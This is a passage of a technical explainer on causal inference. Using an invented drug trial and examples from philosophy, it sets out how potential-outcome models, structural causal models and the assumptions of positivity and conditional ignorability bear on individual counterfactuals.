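# Potential outcomes and structural causal models: how much each says about counterfactuals

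## Potential outcomes, structural causal models and the three levels of causal question

Potential-outcome models and structural causal models are two mathematical frameworks for reasoning about cause and effect. Both describe what would have happened to a person, a firm or a plot of land under a treatment other than the one it received. Researchers who use potential outcomes start with one outcome for each possible treatment, while those who use structural causal models derive these outcomes from equations for how each variable comes about. The frameworks overlap a great deal, but as ordinarily used they differ in how much they imply about a single individual. A small invented trial is enough to show the difference.

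Doctors enrol several thousand patients who have the same illness and toss a coin for each to decide whether they get a drug. A month later, 70% of the treated patients have recovered, against 50% of the untreated. If the trial is large enough that chance error doesn't matter, and everybody sticks to the assigned treatment, then the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. But any given patient who took the drug and recovered might have recovered without it, since half of the untreated patients did.

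### One patient, two outcomes

Let $T$ be the treatment, with $T=1$ for the drug and $T=0$ for no drug, and let $Y$ be the outcome, with $Y=1$ for recovery. A *potential outcome* $Y_t$ is the outcome that a patient would have if the treatment were $t$. Each patient in the trial therefore has two, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, and on this way of looking at things both belong to the patient before the coin lands. The toss decides only which of them anybody gets to see. That is the *consistency* rule,

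$$Y = Y_T,$$

or in words: the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment actually received.

The rule requires the treatment to be one definite thing. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give obesity as the classic case that fails this requirement, because people reach a body-mass index above 30 in many ways and there is no reason to expect them all to affect the heart alike. Writing $Y_t$ with a single subscript also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causality*, describe two people with headaches in the same room. Unless the second person takes an aspirin, their complaining keeps the first person's headache going. Neither problem arises in the invented trial.

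No patient both takes the drug and goes without it, so for every patient one of the two potential outcomes stays out of sight. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and discussed two ways round it. One is to assume enough sameness over time or between units. Somebody who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on is confident that it would otherwise have stayed dark, because lamps don't usually come on by themselves; Holland's point is that the confidence rests on an assumption, and an untestable one. The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate an average:

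$$E[Y_1 - Y_0] = E[Y_1] - E[Y_0] = 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2.$$

The left-hand side concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody sees together. The right-hand side needs only two separate averages, and the coin toss makes each arm of the trial a fair sample for estimating one of them. Not every summary can be split this way. Imbens and Rubin note that the median of the individual differences is generally not the difference between the medians.

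### From crop yields to causal graphs

The notation originated in a 1923 essay on comparing crop varieties, written in Polish by the statistician Jerzy Neyman (then Splawa-Neyman) and published in English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). Neyman gave every plot in a field an "unknown potential yield" for every variety. He modelled the experiment as a set of urns, one per variety, each holding one ball per plot with the potential yield written on it. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from all the others, because an experimenter can sow each plot only once.

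Neyman wanted the standard deviation of the difference between two varieties' average yields, but his formula contained $r$, the correlation between the two potential yields on the same plot. Each plot is sown with only one variety, so $r$ cannot be estimated directly. Neyman advised setting $r=1$, which amounts to assuming that both varieties respond alike to the soil. If that is wrong, the formula overstates the uncertainty. The paper that introduced potential outcomes therefore already needed an assumption about how a unit's potential outcomes are related.

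By the mid-1930s, according to *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020), Ronald Fisher understood potential outcomes well enough to distinguish two hypotheses of "no effect". His own was that the treatment changes no unit's outcome, while Neyman's was that it leaves the mean unchanged, so gains on some plots could offset losses on others. The two men fell out publicly over a paper that Neyman read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1935. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, quote Fisher as replying, in part, that Neyman thought a different question more important than the one Fisher had set out to answer. Economists of the period also had the idea of potential outcomes. Jan Tinbergen, an example in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), distinguished the price as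 an argument of the supply and demand functions from the price at which the market settled.

For decades, though, statisticians used the notation for experiments but not for observational data, until Donald Rubin applied it to both. His *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) recommended randomisation wherever possible but defended carefully controlled nonrandomised data as a reasonable and often necessary basis for causal estimates. Rubin did not know then that Neyman had already defined potential outcomes. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), he says he learned this when Neyman's work was translated in 1990. Holland called the framework "Rubin's model", while conceding that Rubin would credit the ideas to Fisher's time, and the name "Rubin causal model" is still in use.

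Structural causal models have different origins. Wang and colleagues trace the equations to econometrics, in particular to Haavelmo in 1943 and to Strotz and Wold in 1960, and the graphs to the path diagrams Sewall Wright drew in 1921. From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined equations and graphs into a general method for working out the effects of interventions. Imbens and Rubin call Pearl's work interesting but report that they have not found the approach helpful for drawing causal inferences in their own work.

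### Equations, noise and interventions

A *structural causal model*, or SCM, is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability law for the noise. Two equations suffice for the trial:

$$T := f_T(U_T), \qquad Y := f_Y(T, U_Y).$$

The sign $:=$ means that the right side determines the left, and not the other way about. $U_T$ is the coin toss. $U_Y$ stands for everything else that bears on whether the patient recovers: age, say, or how far the illness has advanced. Since the coin has nothing to do with the patient, the two noise terms are independent. (Usage varies here. Wang and colleagues point out that some definitions of an SCM require independent noise and others don't. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, covers only models with independent noise, which is what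 "Markovian" in the title refers to.)

For example, let $U_Y$ be a severity score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a patient recover exactly when $U_Y < 0.5 + 0.2\,T$. Then 50% of patients recover without the drug (those with scores below 0.5) and 70% recover with it (those with scores below 0.7), which matches the trial's results.

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the other equations and the noise unchanged. To model giving everybody the drug, we replace the equation for $T$ with $T := 1$. The second equation then gives the potential outcome $Y_1 = f_Y(1, U_Y)$. Setting $T := 0$ instead gives $Y_0 = f_Y(0, U_Y)$. Pearl writes these two operations as $do(T=1)$ and $do(T=0)$. The user of an SCM therefore computes potential outcomes, whereas Neyman and Rubin took them as given, and researchers still argue over whether the two frameworks are formally equivalent. Both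 computations use the same $U_Y$, so a patient's score determines both outcomes. For example, a patient who scores 0.6 recovers with the drug and stays ill without it.

All of this assumes that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn that administering a treatment can change how patients behave or how the outcome is measured, in which case $f_Y$ is a different function after the intervention.

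A *causal graphical model* contains less than an SCM. It consists of a causal graph, here the single arrow $T \to Y$, and the probability distribution of each variable given its direct causes, but no equations. In the example, each side of the coin has probability one half, and the probability of recovery is 70% with the drug and 50% without it. An intervention sets $T=1$ for everybody and leaves the recovery probabilities unchanged. The model then gives the recovery rate in that population. It doesn't specify how the same patient would have responded to the other treatment, because it has no $U_Y$ to hold fixed.

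We can turn any SCM into a causal graphical model by keeping the probabilities its equations imply and discarding the equations. The lecture notes *Frameworks for Statistical Causality* accordingly place causal graphs among the frameworks that impose the least structure, structural equations with independent noise at the other extreme, and potential outcomes somewhere in between.

### Margins, cells and couplings

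Two potential outcomes with two possible values each make four kinds of patient. Some would recover with or without the drug, some only with it, some only without it, and some in neither case. Imbens and Rubin list the same four for aspirin and a headache. The table below labels the four kinds and shows what the trial provides.

| | $Y_0=1$: recovers without the drug | $Y_0=0$: does not recover without it | Total |
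|---|---|---|---|
| **$Y_1=1$: recovers with the drug** | always recovers: ? | helped: ? | 70% |
| **$Y_1=0$: does not recover with it** | harmed: ? | never recovers: ? | 30% |
| **Total** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The totals, or margins, come from the trial, the right-hand column from the treated arm and the bottom row from the untreated arm. Each is a *marginal law*, the distribution of the outcome under one treatment. The four cells make up the *joint counterfactual law*, the distribution of one patient's outcomes under both treatments together, and the trial doesn't show which cell any patient belongs in. A treated patient who recovers belongs in the top row, but may be a patient who always recovers or one whom the drug helped. An untreated patient who recovers belongs in the first column, but may be a patient who always recovers or one whom the drug would have harmed. Enrolling more patients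 makes the margins more precise but doesn't show how patients are divided among the cells.

A *coupling* of two marginal laws is any joint law that has them as its margins. The trial's two marginal laws have many couplings, of which these are two:

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-score model | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Independent outcomes | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% |

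The first row follows from the severity score, since patients below 0.5 always recover, those from 0.5 to 0.7 recover only with the drug, and the rest stay ill regardless. The second row results if a patient's outcome with the drug is independent of their outcome without it, so that $0.7 \times 0.5 = 35\%$ recover either way. The share helped minus the share harmed is 20 points in both rows, as it must be in any coupling of these margins, because that difference is the average effect. But the drug harms nobody in the first row and 15% of patients in the second. Neyman's $r$, applied to patients instead of plots, is about 0.65 in the first case and zero in the second. A physician with the complete trial data could not tell which row is right, or whether either is. Wang and colleagues state the general result that observed data, even from a randomised experiment, do not reveal the dependence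 between potential outcomes.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual. In the trial, an observational question is "What share of the patients who took the drug recovered?" Counting gives 70%. An interventional question is "What share of all patients would recover if doctors gave everybody the drug?" The answer is also 70%, but only because a coin flip decided who got the drug.

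In ordinary practice the two numbers can differ. Suppose that half the patients are young and half are old. With the drug, 90% of the young and 50% of the old recover; without it, 70% and 30% do. Doctors give the drug to three in four of their young patients but only one in four of the old. The hospital's records will then show 80% recovery among patients who took the drug and 40% among those who did not. This gap is twice the one in the trial, but if everybody took the drug, 70% would still recover.

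The counterfactual question is whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. The margins do not determine the answer. If the severity-score model is right, 50 of every 70 such patients would have recovered anyway, a probability of about 71%. If the two outcomes are independent, it is 35 of every 70, or 50%. De Lara describes the step from the second level to the third as going from a family of marginal laws to a joint law over them.

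An interventional effect can be zero while the counterfactual effect is as large as it could be. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. You say heads and lose. Guessing heads has the same expected payoff as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But if you had said tails on this occasion, you would have been $10,000 richer. We know this because the guess doesn't affect how the coin lands, so the payoff from one guess determines the payoff from the other. The trial provides no comparable knowledge about a patient.

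## General causation and singular causation

Doctors can learn from the trial's margins that the drug works, but not whether it cured a particular patient. *General causation* is philosophers' name for what a treatment does across a population or group, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". *Singular causation* is their name for what a treatment did, or would have done, in a particular case, as in "David's smoking caused him to develop lung cancer". *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (Hitchcock 1995) opens with these two examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) uses the names type causation and token causation.

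A general causal claim can be true even if no matching singular claim is. Hitchcock points out that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, although nobody has ever died that way. The claim about David, by contrast, is false unless he smoked and developed cancer. A singular claim can also be true when the matching general claim is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, although hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general.

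General and singular causal claims can even be opposed. In a story by I. J. Good that Hitchcock retells, Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff at Sherlock Holmes, with a 90% chance of killing him. Watson gets there first and, unable to see Holmes, pushes the boulder in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%. The boulder crushes Holmes anyway, so Watson's push killed him even though pushes like it prevent deaths.

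The philosopher Ellery Eells concluded that very little about either kind of causation follows from the other. Hitchcock disagrees, and holds that a causal claim is usually relative to an alternative. For example, smoking one pack a day causes lung cancer compared with smoking none, but inhibits it compared with smoking two. Watson's push lowered the chance of death compared with Moriarty's and raised it compared with leaving the boulder alone, so part of the conflict comes from switching the comparison. Switching can't explain all of it, because the trial always compares the drug with no drug, and its result still leaves open what the drug did for any one patient.

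In the probabilistic theories that Hitchcock discusses, a general cause raises the probability of its effect against a fixed background. Philosophers disagree about how many backgrounds this must hold in. Eells requires all of them, while others accept a cause that raises the probability in some backgrounds and lowers it in none. A drug that helps most young patients and hurts most old ones fails both tests, though it may still pass a third, which requires only a weighted majority of backgrounds. All three tests compare the probability of the effect with and without the treatment. They don't depend on the joint distribution of one person's two outcomes, so the marginal distributions within each background are enough.

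### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statisticians have their own distinction, between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. Holland thought that statistics could contribute to the study of the effects of causes, and that shifting the emphasis to them was itself an important result of bringing statistics to the subject.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain the difference through the example of Ann, who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large trial on people like her, 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, against 12% of those who did not. She can take these figures as her own chances of recovery with and without aspirin, and they are all she needs to decide. Later, she has taken the aspirin and the headache has gone. She knows that both events happened, but not whether the aspirin caused her recovery. The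 same trial only puts limits on the probability that it did.

Ann's first question is about one person, so "effects of causes" is not just another name for general causation. This question is the easier one because she can consider her options one at a time. She must still be like the people in the trial, and an onlooker who sees her reach for the aspirin may infer that her headache is unusually bad and lower both figures. When she looks back, she has to consider the two outcomes together, because she wants to know what would have happened without aspirin to a headache that went away with it. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, therefore argue that counterfactual concepts are unnecessary for studying the effects of causes but necessary for studying the causes of effects.

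In the statisticians' sense, a question about the causes of an effect concerns an individual case, such as whether smoking caused Ted's lung cancer. An epidemiologist who asks which exposures raise the rate of lung cancer in a city also starts from an effect and looks for causes, but the answer is a list of exposures and what each does. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) therefore counts this kind of search as a study of the effects of causes. Dawid and colleagues warn against turning a question about an individual case into a question about *the* cause. Suppose Ted smoked for 20 years and also lived beside a polluted road. If his cancer needed both exposures, it would not have developed had either been absent. It is then true both that smoking caused the cancer and that pollution did, and the probabilities of such claims can add up to more than one.

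### Marginal, joint and individual quantities

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, classify causal quantities by the information needed to determine them. They place quantities that require only the marginal distributions of the potential outcomes on Pearl's second level, and those that depend on the joint distribution or on one individual's outcomes on the third.

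The average effect needs only marginal laws, although $Y_1 - Y_0$ mentions both outcomes of the same patient. To see why, write $p(y_1, y_0)$ for the joint law and take the average over it:

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0] = \sum_{y_1, y_0} (y_1 - y_0)\, p(y_1, y_0) = \sum_{y_1} y_1\, p(y_1) - \sum_{y_0} y_0\, p(y_0).$$

The part of the sum that involves $y_1$ depends on $y_0$ only through $p$, so summing over $y_0$ leaves the marginal distribution of $Y_1$. Similarly, summing the other part over $y_1$ leaves the marginal distribution of $Y_0$.

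The step works for any function that is a sum of a term in $Y_1$ alone and a term in $Y_0$ alone. The variance of the effect across patients involves the square of $Y_1 - Y_0$, which contains the product $Y_1 Y_0$, and the average of a product depends on how the two outcomes go together. That is where Neyman's $r$ comes from. The share harmed depends on the joint law too, because a patient counts as harmed only if $Y_0 = 1$ and $Y_1 = 0$ hold together. The severity-score model and the model with independent outcomes, which fit the trial equally well, give these values:

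| Quantity | What it requires | Severity-score model | Independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | marginal laws | 20 points | 20 points |
| Recovery rate with the drug divided by rate without | marginal laws | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Variance of the effect across patients | joint law | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Share harmed | joint law | 0% | 15% |
| Share cured by the drug, among those who would otherwise stay ill | joint law | 40% | 70% |

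In research on persuasion, the counterpart of the last quantity is the proportion of people who would say yes if they received a message and no if they did not.

Quantile effects compare a quantile of the outcome, such as the median, with and without treatment. They too depend only on the marginal distributions, but they are easy to misread. Suppose three patients would be ill for one, two and three weeks without a drug, and for two, three and one weeks, respectively, with it. The two distributions are identical, so the average effect and every quantile effect are zero, even though the drug prolongs two of the illnesses and shortens the third by two weeks.

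A drug can also raise the average survival rate while killing some patients. Wu and Wang describe two subgroups in which 40% of patients survive without treatment and 60% survive with it. In one, the treatment saves 20% of patients and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% but kills another 30% who would have lived without it. The average effect is 20 percentage points in both, so a trial that reported only survival rates would show no difference between them. People disagree about whether doctors should treat the two subgroups differently.

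Someone who knew that the treatment kills 30% of a subgroup would still not know which patients it kills. The joint law gives probabilities for an individual, and only sometimes a definite answer. In the severity-score model, a treated patient who stays ill has a score of at least 0.7 and would certainly have stayed ill without the drug. For a treated patient who recovers, the model gives only a 71% chance of recovery without the drug. A doctor would need the patient's own score to say more.

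Wu and Wang argue that a claim about an individual's unobserved outcome refers to something definite only if we treat each of that person's potential outcomes as fixed rather than random. Dawid and colleagues similarly question whether a counterfactual has a definite truth value. Someone who rejects the assumption that potential outcomes are fixed can still talk about the average effect, since it doesn't depend on a hidden fact about each person.

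### Borderline cases

The *effect of treatment on the treated* is $E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T=1]$, the average gain among those who took the drug. It includes $E[Y_0 \mid T=1]$, the recovery rate those people would have had without it. Because this term combines the treatment people received with the one they didn't, the effect can count as a third-level quantity in Pearl's notation. Wu and Wang place it on the second level because it needs only the marginal distributions of $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ among the treated. They stress that this is a difference in convention and that both sides can agree on what the data identify. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) is devoted to identifying this quantity.

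The hospital from the earlier example provides a calculation. Its doctors treat half of their patients, of whom 80% recover, and 40% of the other half recover. Suppose that the trial drew on the same population, so that 50% would recover if nobody took the drug. That figure averages over the patients the doctors treat and those they don't:

$$0.5 = 0.5 \times E[Y_0 \mid T=1] + 0.5 \times 0.4.$$

Hence $E[Y_0 \mid T=1] = 0.6$, and the effect on the treated is $0.8 - 0.6$, or 20 percentage points. We did not need to specify how any patient's two potential outcomes are related.

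Sometimes the causal graph and the observed probabilities determine a counterfactual quantity without a second source of data. If the graph is $T \to Y$ with independent noise, the treated and untreated patients are alike except for the drug, so $E[Y_0 \mid T=1]$ is the recovery rate among the untreated. Every structural causal model with that graph and those probabilities gives the same value, even if their joint laws differ. A quantity can thus have a counterfactual form and still describe general causation. De Lara allows for this, writing that interventional questions concern only general causes whereas *many* counterfactual questions, not all, concern singular ones. Conversely, the marginal laws alone can sometimes establish singular causation. If nobody ever recovered without the drug, they would show that it cured every treated patient who got better. The distinction between general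 and singular causation therefore doesn't match the one between Pearl's second and third levels.

Not everybody accepts that the levels form a ladder. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, treat interventions and counterfactuals as two separate additions to probability theory. Their example is a student who skipped a revision class and failed. We can ask whether the student would have passed if forced to attend, or if we had observed that they attended. Only the first question involves an intervention, and the answers can differ because a student who attends unforced may also study harder.

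The quantity $E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X=x]$, where $X$ might include age, genes and medical history, is an average over everybody with the same $x$, though people often mistake it for a personal effect. Wu and Wang imagine ten such people with an average effect of 0.1, of whom five gain 1 and five lose 0.8. Treating everybody whose group has a positive average effect would harm half of them. More covariates make the groups smaller, but the problem remains as long as the effect can differ between people in the same group. In the severity-score model, solving it would require knowing whether each patient's score lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

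Conditioning on the person's own outcome as well, as in $E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X=x, Y=y]$, differs from adding another covariate because $Y$ is itself one of the two potential outcomes. The expectation therefore depends on how the two are jointly distributed, which the marginal laws don't determine. De Lara describes an invented trial in which Alice receives a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5. According to the trial's dose-response curve, raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves health by about 1.9 points on average. But Alice scored well below the average of 7.8 for her dose, and whatever held her back might or might not have done so again at a dose of 6. The curve doesn't settle which. Answering that would require the joint law, and even then the answer would generally be an average over all patients with Alice's dose and score.

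### A death with a backup cause

Suppose now that we do know both outcomes for one person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia has a terminal disease. Her doctors mean to ease her pain with morphine but give her too much because of a clerical error, and she dies of the overdose. Without the overdose, the disease would have killed her within the same week. If the outcome is whether she dies within the week, the overdose makes no difference to it, yet nearly everyone judges that the overdose caused her death. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced.

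A second patient could have the same disease and receive the same overdose, but survive it and die of the disease later that week. This patient would have the same two potential outcomes as Patricia. The morphine killed Patricia and not the second patient, but the joint law of treatment and death doesn't distinguish the two cases. A joint law can only settle whether somebody would have died without the treatment, which is a narrower question than what killed them.

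One reply, which works in some cases but not all, is to describe the outcome more precisely. If Patricia died on Monday and would otherwise have died on Tuesday, the overdose did make a difference to whether she was alive on Monday night. The encyclopedia also describes Quentin, a cancer patient who dies of pneumonia because chemotherapy has weakened his immune system. If the cancer would have killed him at exactly the same moment without the chemotherapy, then the chemotherapy made no difference to whether he was alive at any given time.

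Another reply is to model the steps in between. Billy and Suzy both have a grievance against a neighbour. Billy says that he will throw a rock at the neighbour's window, so Suzy stays at home, and Billy's rock breaks it. Let $B$ and $C$ stand for Suzy's and Billy's grievances, $A$ and $D$ for their throws, and $E$ for the broken window:

$$A := B \text{ and not } C, \qquad D := C, \qquad E := A \text{ or } D.$$

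Without Billy's grievance, Suzy would have thrown instead, so the window would still have broken. But if we hold fixed that Suzy did not throw and take away Billy's grievance, the window does not break, which is the result we want if his grievance was a cause. Many counterfactual theories of causation use this kind of dependence.

The same equations also fit a story in which that method gives a strange answer. A boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, jumps aside and lives:

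| Variable | Window | Hiker | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | Suzy has a grievance | no other danger is present | true |
| $C$ | Billy has a grievance | the boulder comes loose | true |
| $A$ | Suzy throws | the hiker is in no danger | false |
| $D$ | Billy throws | the hiker jumps aside | true |
| $E$ | the window breaks | the hiker survives | true |

If we hold the danger fixed and take the boulder away, the hiker has no reason to jump and dies. The earlier reasoning then implies that the falling boulder caused the hiker to survive. The philosopher Ned Hall denies this, and if he is right, the equations and the actual values of the variables do not determine what caused what. Several philosophers have responded by adding information about which events are normal and which are deviant, though others criticise this approach. A few instead reject the judgment that created the problem,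 namely that a preempting event like Patricia's overdose is a cause.

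## What conditional ignorability fixes and what it leaves open

In the invented trial, a coin toss decided who got the drug, so the recovery rates in the two arms are the marginal laws of $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. Much of what people know about treatments comes from places like the hospital, where doctors choose who gets them. Researchers who use potential outcomes often assume positivity and conditional ignorability for such data. If both hold, the hospital's records yield the same marginal laws as a trial would. But neither these assumptions nor a coin toss restricts the joint counterfactual law any further than the marginal laws do.

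### Positivity and the two forms of ignorability

Let $X$ stand for the covariates, the things on record about a patient from before the treatment. In the hospital example $X$ is just "young" or "old". *Positivity* requires that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the drug and some chance of going without it:

$$0 < P(T=1 \mid X=x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that occurs.}$$

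The hospital meets this condition, since its doctors treat three in four young patients and one in four old patients. If they treated every young patient, the records would contain no evidence of how young patients do without the drug. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also raises the philosophical worry that $Y_0$ may not be well defined for someone who was always going to be treated.

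*Conditional ignorability* comes in a separate form and a joint form. In the separate form, each potential outcome taken alone is independent of treatment among patients with the same covariates:

$$Y_0 \perp T \mid X \quad\text{and}\quad Y_1 \perp T \mid X.$$

In the joint form, the pair is independent of treatment:

$$(Y_0, Y_1) \perp T \mid X.$$

The joint form implies the separate one, because whatever is independent of a pair is independent of each member. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, calls the separate form "single-outcome" ignorability and the joint form "cross-outcome" ignorability. Other writers call them weak and strong, respectively. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin used the joint form in their original 1983 formulation.

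For the hospital, the separate form implies that the treated young patients would have recovered without the drug at the same rate as the untreated young patients, which was 70%. That would be false if the doctors preferred to treat fitter young patients and the records didn't include fitness. We can't check this from the records, because nobody observes $Y_0$ for a treated patient. People have to argue for the assumption from what they know about how doctors decide whom to treat.

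The textbook describes a process under which both forms of ignorability hold. In this process, $Y_0$ depends on the covariates and further factors $V_0$, $Y_1$ depends on the covariates and further factors $V_1$, and treatment depends on the covariates and something else, $V$, which is independent of the pair $(V_0, V_1)$. Both forms hold whether $V_0$ and $V_1$ are identical, unrelated or opposed.

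### From the records to the marginal laws

With positivity, the separate form and the consistency rule, it takes two steps to get from a potential outcome to something in the records:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(Y_t = y \mid X=x) &= P(Y_t = y \mid X=x,\, T=t) && \text{(ignorability)}\\
&= P(Y = y \mid X=x,\, T=t) && \text{(consistency).}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because, among patients with the same covariates, knowing who got which treatment doesn't change the distribution of $Y_t$. Positivity guarantees that there are patients with $X=x$ and $T=t$, without whom the right-hand side would have no meaning. The second line applies the consistency rule. To get the marginal law for the whole population, we average over the covariates:

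$$P(Y_t = y) = \sum_x P(Y=y \mid X=x,\, T=t)\, P(X=x).$$

In the hospital, 90% of the treated young patients and 50% of the treated old ones recover, and each age group makes up half of the population. The formula gives a recovery rate under treatment of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, which matches the trial. The raw recovery rate among treated patients is 80% because three quarters of them are young. For untreated patients, the raw rate is 40% and the formula gives 50%.

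This kind of adjustment can change a conclusion. In American survey data that the textbook analyses, children who take part in school meal programmes have a body-mass index about 0.53 higher on average than children who don't. After regression adjustment for covariates such as age and family income, the estimated difference is −0.02.

Occasionally an experiment is available to check an adjusted estimate. According to the textbook, Robert LaLonde found in 1986 that many traditional methods for estimating a job-training programme's effect on earnings from observational data gave quite different answers from the randomised experiment. Dehejia and Wahba reanalysed the data in 1999 with methods designed for causal inference and came close to the experimental result. This is some evidence that adjustment can recover an average effect, at least in a favourable case, but there is no such benchmark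 for the joint law of the potential outcomes.

The separate form is enough because the derivation deals with one treatment at a time, so the calculation for $Y_1$ doesn't involve $Y_0$. De Lara notes that most causal-inference methods require nothing stronger. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) presents an approach that does without potential outcomes and describes only how the distribution of the outcome depends on the treatment. The separate form has a counterpart in that approach, but the joint form does not, because nothing there corresponds to a joint law of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$.

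### Why every coupling survives

The joint form of conditional ignorability includes both potential outcomes, but it doesn't narrow down how they are related. We can prove this by constructing a population for the purpose.

Let $P$ be the distribution of covariates, treatments and outcomes in the records. For each covariate value $x$, the derivation above gives the marginal laws of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$. Let $\pi_x$ be any coupling of these two laws. To create an imaginary patient, we draw covariates $x$ from their distribution in the records, then draw the pair $(Y_0, Y_1)$ from $\pi_x$. We assign the drug with probability $P(T=1 \mid X=x)$, independently of the pair given $x$, and let the observed outcome be $Y_T$.

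This population satisfies consistency by construction. It satisfies positivity because the treatment probabilities are those of the records, and joint ignorability because the weighted coin ignores the pair. It remains to check that it produces the same data. Writing $Q$ for its distribution,

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(X=x, T=t, Y=y) &= P(X=x)\, P(T=t \mid X=x)\, \pi_x(Y_t = y)\\
&= P(X=x)\, P(T=t \mid X=x)\, P(Y=y \mid X=x,\, T=t)\\
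&= P(X=x, T=t, Y=y).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because $\pi_x$ has the marginal laws that we derived from the records. Since $\pi_x$ was an arbitrary coupling, every coupling fits both the data and the assumptions. A model is *underspecified* if its assumptions are compatible with more than one joint counterfactual law. This model is underspecified unless, in every covariate group, one of the treatments always has the same outcome, as when nobody recovers without the drug. The proof also covers the trial, where there are no covariates to condition on and the coin is fair.

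De Lara gives an example with outcomes on a continuous scale. Take the units with covariate value $x$, and let $U$ be bell-shaped noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one model,

$$Y_0 = x + U, \qquad Y_1 = x + 1 + U,$$

so the treatment raises every unit's outcome by exactly 1. In the other, the noise changes sign in whichever outcome we don't observe. An untreated unit has $Y_0 = x + U$ and $Y_1 = x + 1 - U$, and a treated unit has $Y_0 = x - U$ and $Y_1 = x + 1 + U$. The observed outcomes are the same as before. Joint ignorability still holds, because $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution and the pair is therefore distributed alike in both arms. The average effect is still 1. But the individual effects now have a standard deviation of 2, and about 31% of them are negative.

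### What the joint form adds

Two fair coins show the difference between the forms. Let $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ be independent, each equal to 1 with probability one half, and let $T=1$ exactly when they differ. For example, suppose a test detects whether a patient's illness reacts to the drug but not whether the reaction is good or bad. The doctor treats every patient whose illness reacts, and nobody records the test result.

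| $Y_0$ | $Y_1$ | Probability | $T$ | Observed $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

$Y_0$ is 1 for half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients, and the same is true of $Y_1$. The separate form therefore holds, and comparing the arms gives the correct average effect, which is zero. The joint form fails completely, because the pair $(Y_0, Y_1)$ determines the treatment. The drug cured half of the treated patients and harmed the other half, but it would have made no difference to any untreated patient.

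Under the joint form, the pair of potential outcomes is independent of treatment given $X$, so patients with the same covariates have the same coupling in both arms. The separate form alone allows the coupling to differ between arms, provided that both couplings have the right marginal laws. For instance, the treated patients might all have De Lara's constant effect of 1, while the effects vary among the untreated patients.

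The joint form's extra content doesn't change which joint laws are possible for the population as a whole. If the treated and untreated arms have different couplings of the same two marginal laws, the weighted average of those couplings is also a coupling of those laws, and the joint form allows it too. The joint form does let a researcher apply what they learn about the coupling among treated patients to untreated patients with the same covariates. Assigning treatment by a fair coin toss justifies the joint form, because the toss is independent of everything about the patient, including both potential outcomes.

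The textbook calls the difference between the forms "rather technical" and uses one name for both, which is reasonable when treatment itself is ignorable and the target is an average effect. The difference can matter when researchers rely on an *instrument*, something that affects the outcome only by shifting treatment, such as random encouragement to take a drug. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) compares the two forms of independence from the instrument when hidden factors may influence treatment up to some cap (a cap of 1 means no influence). With yes-or-no outcomes, the joint form leaves the bounds on the average effect unchanged for caps up to 3. For any cap above 3, it narrows the bounds for some possible data, because the highest possible mean of $Y_1$ and the lowest possible mean of $Y_0$ may require different joint distributions, in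 which case they can't both be true.

### What the margins alone imply

That every coupling survives does not mean that anything is possible, because the marginal laws rule out many joint laws. Write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the recovery rates with and without the drug and $h$ for the share of patients it helps. Once we fix $h$, the margins determine the other three cells:

| | Recovers without the drug | Does not recover without it | Total |
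|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovers with the drug** | $p_1 - h$ | $h$ | $p_1$ |
| **Does not recover with it** | $h - (p_1 - p_0)$ | $1 - p_0 - h$ | $1 - p_1$ |
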